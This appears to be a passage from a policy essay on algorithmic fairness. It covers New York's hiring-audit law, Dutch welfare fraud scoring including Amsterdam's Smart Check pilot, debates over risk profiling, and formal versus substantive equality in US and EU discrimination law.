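Defenders of procedures can reply that most of these companies were free to ignore their own codes, and that a legal duty would work better. New York City has imposed one through Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

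The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview. Dividing the women's selection rate of 40 percent by the men's 50 percent gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

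For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including two reports that employers supplied when contacted. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

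Employers without a published audit have not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law covers its use. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

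The law also gives employers a reason not to publish poor results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue under federal discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors in a related set of interviews thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several knew of clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers' choices about what to post may therefore partly explain the favourable numbers.

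At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the human recruiters who replace a tool.

### Audits that follow the rules

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected more audits, drawing on 44 reports that covered 116 audits and had been published by November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53 percent if just one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

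The researchers traced few of the problems they found to violations of the law. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from other companies, even if almost none of the data comes from its own hiring. If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. For tools that give each applicant a score, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5 percent could have a much larger disparity than this measure shows.

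The most common problem, found in 83 percent of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If the earlier example had 50 more applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or about 27 percent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

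Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers. In the extreme case, where everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those people instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. Neither calculation proves that a tool discriminated, but both make it very hard to defend a claim like one vendor's that its audit ensured its screening was free of "any biases".

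### Weak enforcement and weak rules

New York City's enforcement of the law was also "ineffective", according to the State Comptroller, who audits public agencies and examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same documents.

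The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general.

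Better enforcement would correct only some of the law's failures. The table separates them by the kind of change each would need.

| Problem | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| Complaints go to the wrong office | Better enforcement |
| Officials overlook likely violations in published audits | Better enforcement |
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | A wider definition and a duty to register every tool |
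| A tool with a very low impact ratio is still legal under the city's law | A minimum ratio, or a duty to explain or repair large gaps |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Better data collection, although applicants may decline to answer |
| Nobody has to ask whether the tool should exist | A broader review with the power to refuse |

Only the first two problems are failures of enforcement. The others come mostly from choices in the law and the city's rules, and legislators could choose differently. Local Law 144 set up a narrow procedure that left employers a great deal of discretion, and the city then neglected it, so the law doesn't prove that procedures can't work.

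Even a much stronger audit requirement could not create more jobs or give an applicant the training she missed. A hiring tool that selects 5 percent of every group has perfect impact ratios but still rejects 95 percent of each group.

The EU's AI Act requires a broader review, the fundamental rights impact assessment, from public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and from companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. Before first using such a system, the organisation must describe how it plans to use the system, whom it could harm, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. A welfare office that scored applicants for benefits would normally have to do this. It would find it harder than a New York employer to declare itself exempt, because a system on the Act's high-risk list always counts as high-risk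 if it profiles individuals.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this and other rules on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for the uses on that list. There is no enforcement record yet to show whether the assessments change decisions. Under the Act, the welfare office must send its results to a national supervisory authority, but it can start using the score without the authority's approval.

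## Whether a carefully designed system can still be unjust: Dutch welfare fraud detection

Dutch public bodies were scoring benefit claimants years before the AI Act required anyone to assess how a score might affect people's rights. Two models, the tax authorities' for childcare benefits and Rotterdam's for welfare, failed badly. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model and carried out almost every check that supporters of ethics reviews recommend. It still abandoned the score, and people who followed the project closely still disagree about whether the checks worked.

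### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to look for incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from earlier applications and scored each new one on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. An official reviewed the highest-scoring ones but couldn't see why they had scored so high, and the parents' payments stopped in the meantime.

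Officials and the rules they applied determined what happened next. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received if a childcare contract was missing a signature. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let her repay in instalments.

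Suppose two families each spent €8,000 on childcare, and an official labelled both as fraudsters over a missing signature. The high-income family had received €2,664 in benefits, so it could ask to repay in instalments. The low-income family had received €7,680 and had to repay all of it at once. The authorities also had a reason to be harsh, because they had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection.

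The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, some of whom had lost their homes or jobs.

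Changing one part of the system at a time helps show what the model contributed. If the authorities had picked families at random but kept the recovery rules, a family with a missing signature would still have lost thousands of euros. If they had kept the model but reclaimed only what they had overpaid, far fewer families would have been ruined, but parents without Dutch citizenship would still have had their payments stopped more often.

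Removing citizenship from the model wouldn't have ended the discrimination either, because officials also used nationality on their own initiative. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, so the 35,000 false accusations can't all be attributed to the algorithm.

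### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, on average about 1,000 a year. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, and it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and young people. The city's evaluation found it only marginally more accurate than picking people at random. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, pointed out that people could now be investigated without having done anything suspicious.

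The training data was also poor because, according to DataEthics.eu, it mixed deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, so the model could treat someone who had trouble with Dutch forms like someone who had lied on them. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after an external ethics review. The city later admitted that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

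A competent bias audit would have caught much of this. Rotterdam's failure is therefore a good reason to use the procedures that critics of data ethics consider inadequate. Amsterdam's project is a better test of those critics' position.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends it to an investigator if it looks suspicious. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

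In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and make the screening less biased than it was when caseworkers did it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project and analyses the code and the results.

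It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each input adds to an application's score. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

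The model's main weakness was probably its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they normally dealt with. Problems were therefore much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' biases.

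The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out a human rights assessment and published an entry in the government's register of algorithms.

### The Participation Council's objection

One of the bodies the city consulted was the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, which first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But after two more meetings the council still opposed the plan, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It said that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

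The 3 percent figure matters because false flags are hard to avoid when fraud is rare. Suppose the city receives 1,600 applications, 48 of them fraudulent. A score that caught 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flagged only 10 percent of the other applicants would produce 38 correct flags and 155 wrong ones.

Caseworkers face the same problem, however, so the figure doesn't show that an algorithm would do worse than a person. Smart Check also screened for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. The figure is a better argument against subjecting every applicant to this kind of suspicion, whether a caseworker or an algorithm does the screening.

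The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote.

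Research suggests that the Participation Council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from AI with a higher risk of a wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The choices were hypothetical and concerned awarding benefits rather than detecting fraud, but the findings are a good reason for officials not to guess what claimants would accept.

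### Which errors should be equal?

The city had to decide what an unbiased score would look like. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group whom the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
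| False positive rate: share of people with sound applications whom the model flagged wrongly | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that unjustified investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It saw the false discovery rate as mainly a measure of the model's efficiency.

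This choice is defensible, but it treats the groups equally without treating innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones counted as investigation-worthy. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 13.7 percent, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 26 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 34 percent chance. Fairness measures conflicted here, as they usually do, so the city had to choose which to equalise, and none of the bodies that approved Smart Check could have changed that.

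### The tests and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

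The city compared these results with its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and to sound applications from people with non-Western ones, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The city hadn't checked the results for full-time parents, and the gap in false positive rates between them and other applicants grew too.

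Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

In a pilot from June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new welfare applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags now had consequences. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals, so the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people but investigated more, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

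Part of this failure had a simple cause. The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants because the training data contained so many problem cases. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The rate for women would have been 22 percent higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The real numbers may have been different, but three months of applications from one city is a small sample for comparing groups, and the samples for comparing subgroups are even smaller.

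De Koning wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

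### Did the checks work?

Defenders of Amsterdam's approach can point out that the city found the original bias before it affected anyone, and ended the pilot within months of finding more. The tax authorities, by contrast, had used their childcare model for years without assessing its effect on human rights. Amsterdam also gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data that it couldn't legally share. Lighthouse Reports notes that this arrangement required some trust, and that the city couldn't reproduce all of its own results, but few public bodies have allowed as much scrutiny.

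The project also exposed the caseworkers' bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that stopping the project meant going back to a process the city knew was biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Both have a point, but the city had so far done little about the bias. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions and then postponed it several times.

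De Zwart agreed that Amsterdam had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit", but thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea". The reviews had led the city to change the inputs, the weights and the fairness measure, but not to reconsider whether it should score welfare applicants. The Participation Council raised that question, but the city continued for another 20 months before stopping because of the error rates. If the pilot had produced good results, officials would presumably have kept the system, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong.

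De Zwart suggested using the same skills to build an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, thought the city should pay more attention to the rising cost of living, the amount of paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Some of this was beyond the city's control. A city spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". This supports a structural account of the problem and suggests that a city that used no algorithm would still be enforcing a harsh law.

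The critics' argument is weaker if it applies only to software. Amsterdam's caseworkers also decide which applicants look suspicious, and cancelling Smart Check didn't change that. Van der Vliet was consistent on this point, saying her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

Smart Check is good evidence that honest testing can stop a system that performs badly. But it can't show that the city would have listened to claimants if the system had performed well, because the bad results gave officials an easier reason to stop it.

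### Amnesty's argument for a ban

Amnesty International thinks that no amount of testing would be enough to justify risk profiling in social security, policing or migration. Its report *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) called for a ban on the practice in these areas, even if a human makes the final decision. The report uses "risk profiling" to mean estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule and using those estimates to choose whom to check.

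Its argument begins with the data. Officials could correct for uneven scrutiny in the past by checking a random sample of people, but poverty and discrimination would still influence who makes mistakes. A profile built on such records picks out people who resemble past offenders, and many of them will belong to groups that already face discrimination. Removing ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent this, because spending patterns or living arrangements can stand in for ethnicity.

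Human rights law requires a strong justification for treating such groups differently, and Amnesty argues that a correlation isn't enough without evidence of a cause. When officials call the result a "risk", they make an inequality in society look like a fact about the person. This is why the subtitle of *Automating Suspicion* describes risk profiling as a "smokescreen" for structural discrimination. In Amnesty's view, an adjustment like Amsterdam's can at best spread the harm more evenly.

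One of Amnesty's own examples shows how a ban might make improper claims harder to find. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a profile to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile took account of their age, their type of education and how far away their parents lived. Investigators found improper claims in 28 to 39 percent of the cases the profile selected, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 percent of a random sample. Amnesty replies that the profile was still wrong in more than 60 percent of the cases it selected and that the burden fell mostly on marginalised people. The government eventually concluded that the system was discriminatory.

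At face value, these figures mean that investigators using the profile checked about two or three honest students for every improper claim they found. With random selection, they would have checked about 26. But the honest students checked under the profile repeatedly came from the same groups. The profile's advantage is also smaller if investigators looked harder at students they already suspected.

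Someone who wants to minimise the number of pointless investigations has a reason to keep a profile like this. Amnesty rejects that reasoning because it believes a government may not discriminate against some people to trouble fewer people overall. This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the figures.

Amnesty's claim that fraud prediction doesn't work is harder to defend than the argument about discrimination, which doesn't depend on the predictions being useless. Rotterdam's model was barely better than chance and Smart Check was about as good as the caseworkers, but DUO's profile found improper claims far more often than random checks did, according to the government's figures.

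### The case for limited profiling

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews algorithms for public bodies, says the government should be allowed to profile welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender. Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023) describes how Rotterdam's model prompted the organisation to present norms for rechecking welfare recipients to the digitalisation minister in November 2023.

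Its method is to test each criterion in a profile separately. Auditors use a random sample to check whether the criterion predicts improper claims, then check whether it is a close stand-in for a trait such as ethnicity. When Algorithm Audit applied this method to DUO's profile, none of the three criteria passed. Age and type of education had no statistical support. Distance from the parents' home did predict improper claims, but it was closely linked to having a migration background. The test is more than a formality, since it can reject an entire profile, but in this case DUO had already used the profile on students.

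Amnesty objected that such tests can confuse correlation with cause. Algorithm Audit answered that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty found that requirement too vague. Algorithm Audit accepts that every criterion is to some extent a proxy, and holds that the government may use any criterion it can objectively justify. Amnesty considers such a justification virtually impossible when the profile affects ethnic groups differently.

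Defenders of profiling gained a more official standard in June 2026. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the research institute TNO, presents a guideline that the Dutch standards body NEN developed with 35 organisations, including TNO and the Tax Administration. Under the guideline, public bodies should define a profile's purpose, examine the data, test for bias and explain their decisions. One minimum requirement is demographic parity, so if an algorithm selects people with a migration background much more often than others, the organisation must justify the difference or change the algorithm.

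Smart Check's original model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, so it would have needed a very good justification. But the guideline is voluntary, and TNO's Cor Veenman says it "does not act as a referee", so a city that fails its own test can still decide that its reason for continuing is good enough.

The Dutch government has received conflicting advice. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, recommended that public bodies replace data-driven profiling with fair alternatives such as random selection. It found little convincing evidence that profiling was more effective than other methods. In June, Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations. The Dutch government (2026) promised in a letter to parliament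 that it would reply to the commission later.

Random selection would give every claimant the same chance of being checked, but it would not help a family that lost thousands of euros over a missing signature.

### What further evidence could show

Amsterdam's pilot was too short to show whether a fair and useful score is possible. A better trial would divide new applications at random between the algorithm, caseworkers and random selection. Investigators wouldn't know which method had chosen a case, and they would check some applications that hadn't been flagged. The city would repeat the trial over several periods, with enough applicants to compare smaller groups such as migrant women.

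If using the score consistently wronged fewer people than relying on caseworkers, and the remaining errors were spread more evenly, the decision to abandon it would look harmful. De Zwart's doubts about engineering fairness would look much stronger if the bias kept moving from one group to another after each correction.

Researchers could test the structural argument by comparing places with different rules about mistakes, but they would have to follow people after the investigation and count delayed payments, debts and abandoned applications. If gentler rules prevented most of the harm regardless of how officials selected people to investigate, it would be better for reformers to focus on getting the legislature to change the rules than on changing the algorithm. The childcare scandal suggests this, but it is only one case, and both the selection method and the rules were bad.

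It would also help to know how often objections from the people affected have led a public body to drop a system that met its accuracy and fairness targets. Even a few clear examples would show that a review can question a system's purpose. If a large number of reviews produced none, the critics would have good evidence that officials consult claimants only about the details.

Amsterdam could learn from these studies how many honest applicants it would have to investigate to find one false claim. The city would still have to decide how many is too many, and whether the people who might be investigated should have a vote on that limit.

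## Whether fairness measures can account for past and structural injustice

Amsterdam's engineers evened out wrongful flags between people with Western and non-Western nationalities without having to know why the two groups' applications differed. Most fairness measures likewise compare groups at the moment of a decision, regardless of what happened before it. Whether they should also account for the past depends on what equality requires, which people were debating long before risk scores existed.

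### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone, whatever their history. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes its usual form as a "fair contest", in which judges apply one standard to everybody and consider only what each person is like at that moment. Substantive equality looks at people's actual positions and chances. Green takes his version partly from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who asks whether a rule helps keep one social group ranked below another. This approach assumes that everyone has the same moral worth, but not that everyone has the same talents.

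A welfare office that makes every applicant file online treats them all alike, but a supporter of substantive equality would want to know how many of them have a computer.

The disagreement is harder to avoid in Sasha Costanza-Chock's example of a university that once excluded women and might now count a class of 90 percent women and people of colour as fair. The best argument for admitting such a class is that the effects of exclusion last a long time. To keep the numbers simple, suppose a university admitted 1,000 men a year and no women for 30 years, then began admitting equal numbers of each. After another 30 years, women would still be only a quarter of the people it had ever admitted. If it admitted 90 percent women instead, the totals would be equal after 37 and a half years. Graduates hire other graduates and give money to the university, so an old imbalance can keep giving men advantages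 even under neutral rules. The university also bears responsibility for the imbalance, because it excluded women.

The most obvious objection is that the policy is unfair to people applying now. If 5,000 equally qualified men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply for the 1,000 places, a man's chance of getting in falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and a woman's rises to 18 percent. The men who lose places excluded nobody, and the women who gain them aren't the ones the university turned away, who are now middle-aged or older and get nothing. A defender can answer that disadvantage passes down through families, but this works much better for race than for sex, because a woman who missed out on a degree in 1960 had less to pass on to her sons as well as her daughters.

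It's also unclear who should be responsible for the repair. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, ask how much of the effect of a trait like race on hiring reflects discrimination by schools and how much reflects discrimination by the employer. A university that never discriminated still gets applicants from unequal schools, and it could reasonably argue that the school system should be responsible.

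People disagree about causes, too. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the Asian students, despite a history of discrimination against them, while the gap between white and Black students comes from such a history. A rule that gave every group the same admission rate would treat both gaps as the same kind of unfairness. Costanza-Chock's phrase "people of colour" also groups East Asian and Black students together. Without some agreement about what caused a gap, nobody can explain why the right figure is 90 percent rather than 60, or work out when the university should stop.

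These objections are strong against using 90 percent as an admissions rule, but much weaker against the underlying point that a contest can be run exactly by its rules and still favour whoever started ahead. In any case, Costanza-Chock, whom Green quotes, thought the law made it "highly unlikely that an algorithmic justice approach will advance".

### American law since 2025

American law contains both ideas of equality. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group much more than others, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, and Congress added them to the main employment discrimination law in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. An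 employer can still win by showing that business necessity justifies the rule, as Potomac Law Group's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains.

Disparate impact matters a great deal for algorithms because software given no data on race can still sort people by race. The impact ratios that New York requires employers to publish are based on the same idea.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order is a clear official statement of formal equality, in which the law promises "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". It argues that employers who can be held liable for a statistical gap will protect themselves by considering race when they hire, so a law against discrimination ends up causing it. That could happen. But the order also describes disparate-impact liability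 as applying "even if everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed", and whether everyone does is usually the point in dispute.

Federal agencies then stopped using the idea, one after another:

- In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).
- In December the Justice Department removed it from the department's rules for organisations that receive federal money, as Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) describe in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*.
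- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it from the main federal rule on fair lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).
- In July 2026 the health department made a change like the Justice Department's, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

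An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the employment law. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. But a worker who suspects a hiring algorithm of discrimination now has to pay for the case and gather the evidence herself.

A separate question is whether a government may name a racial group to help it. Congress passed the Digital Equity Act in 2021 and provided $2.75 billion to get more people online. The Act listed eight groups that the grants were meant to benefit, including veterans, rural residents, people on low incomes and members of racial or ethnic minorities. Trump called the Act unconstitutional and ended the grants in May 2025. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that was expecting more than $25 million,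 sued.

In *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump* (2026), Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the clause on race was unconstitutional, but let the rest of the Act stand. American courts allow the government to classify people by race only if necessary for a compelling purpose. The Supreme Court has accepted just two such purposes: remedying specific past acts of unlawful discrimination and preventing imminent violence in prisons. Bates called closing the gap in internet access "a laudable goal", but a general inequality in society isn't a specific act of discrimination, and Congress hadn't identified any such acts.

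The alliance argued that the grants went to projects serving whole populations, so nobody won or lost a benefit because of their own race. Bates replied that, by that reasoning, officials could favour farm grants for majority-white towns, as long as the towns didn't formally exclude anyone else. It's a good reply, and it shows why formal equality appeals to people who don't trust officials to classify only for good reasons.

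The government has restored the programme without the clause, according to Broadband Communities' *Feds Restore Digital Equity Act Competitive Grant Program*. In a statement published by Tomlin-Crutchfield (2026) as *Court Ruling on Digital Equity Act Continues Judicial Assault on Racial Justice*, Marc Morial, head of the National Urban League, objected that courts acknowledge racial inequality while taking away the tools for dealing with it.

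The effect of the change depends on who falls outside the other seven groups. A poor Black family in rural Mississippi still qualifies through both its income and its location, but a middle-income Black family in a city district that internet companies have neglected for years may no longer qualify.

Costanza-Chock's university would have a slightly better case than most, because it excluded people itself. To justify a racial target, it would still have to identify unlawful acts and show that no milder measure could remedy them, and a 90 percent target would almost certainly fail. Courts apply a somewhat looser test to targets based on sex. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, in the Virginia Law Review, mentions other options for universities, including guaranteed places for the top tenth of every high school class and extra credit for applicants from poor families or under-resourced schools.

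### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law is more open to substantive equality. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Intent doesn't matter. The directive covers education, housing and welfare as well as jobs.

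In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. Residents couldn't read them, while meters in other districts were at normal height. The court left the final decision to a Bulgarian court but explained that the practice could be discriminatory, and that a local shopkeeper who wasn't Roma could also complain because the meters disadvantaged her too.

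For algorithms, the main difference from current American policy is that a European public body must justify a neutral criterion that disadvantages one ethnic group much more than others. The Dutch student finance agency DUO used such a criterion when it selected students by how far they lived from their parents.

European judges are wary of quotas as well. In 2000 the same court rejected a Swedish rule that made universities appoint sufficiently qualified women as professors ahead of better-qualified men. The case was about jobs, not student places, but a fixed 90 percent would meet the same objection.

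### Why a gap exists

Legal arguments about justification quickly become arguments about causes, which fairness measures don't record. Fazelpour and Lipton explain this with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual complaint, then ask what causes the problem, what would fix it and who should act.

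In their view, a parity measure is a small-scale form of ideal theory. The ideal is a world in which two groups get the same results. Any departure from it counts as unfairness, which engineers are then left to reduce. By this standard, a judge who refuses parole to everybody without reading the files is perfectly fair, because both groups get the same result.

Their best example comes from applications to a graduate programme in computer science. Lipton and two colleagues had studied algorithms that cannot use gender as an input but must admit men and women at equal rates. The algorithm used applicants' research fields as a substitute for gender. It favoured people in human-computer interaction, where women were more common, and marked down people in machine learning, where they were rare. The overall admission rates were equal, but women in machine learning, the field that most needed them,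 were worse off than before.

Someone taking a non-ideal approach would first ask why so few women apply in machine learning, and which of the causes the department can change. They would also follow the policy for several years, in case it pushed women away from the field. Fazelpour and Lipton offer no formula for this and say that it requires human thought. However, an office that doesn't want to change anything could delay acting for a long time by continuing to study causes.

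Their approach also gives a different view of the conflict between fairness measures. The office controls only its own predictions, while the applicants' circumstances come from decisions many other people made, so adjusting its score is unlikely to remove every inequality.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a more modest role for fairness measures. Somebody first has to decide who ought to get what. No real system will follow that decision perfectly, so the measure is then used to check whether the departures from it fall mostly on one group. One of their examples shows why the decision can't always be to give everyone the same amount. If ten people each need five units of a medicine and there are only 40 units, everyone would die with equal shares of four, while unequal shares could save eight. A measure could still show whether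 the two who go without always come from the same part of town.

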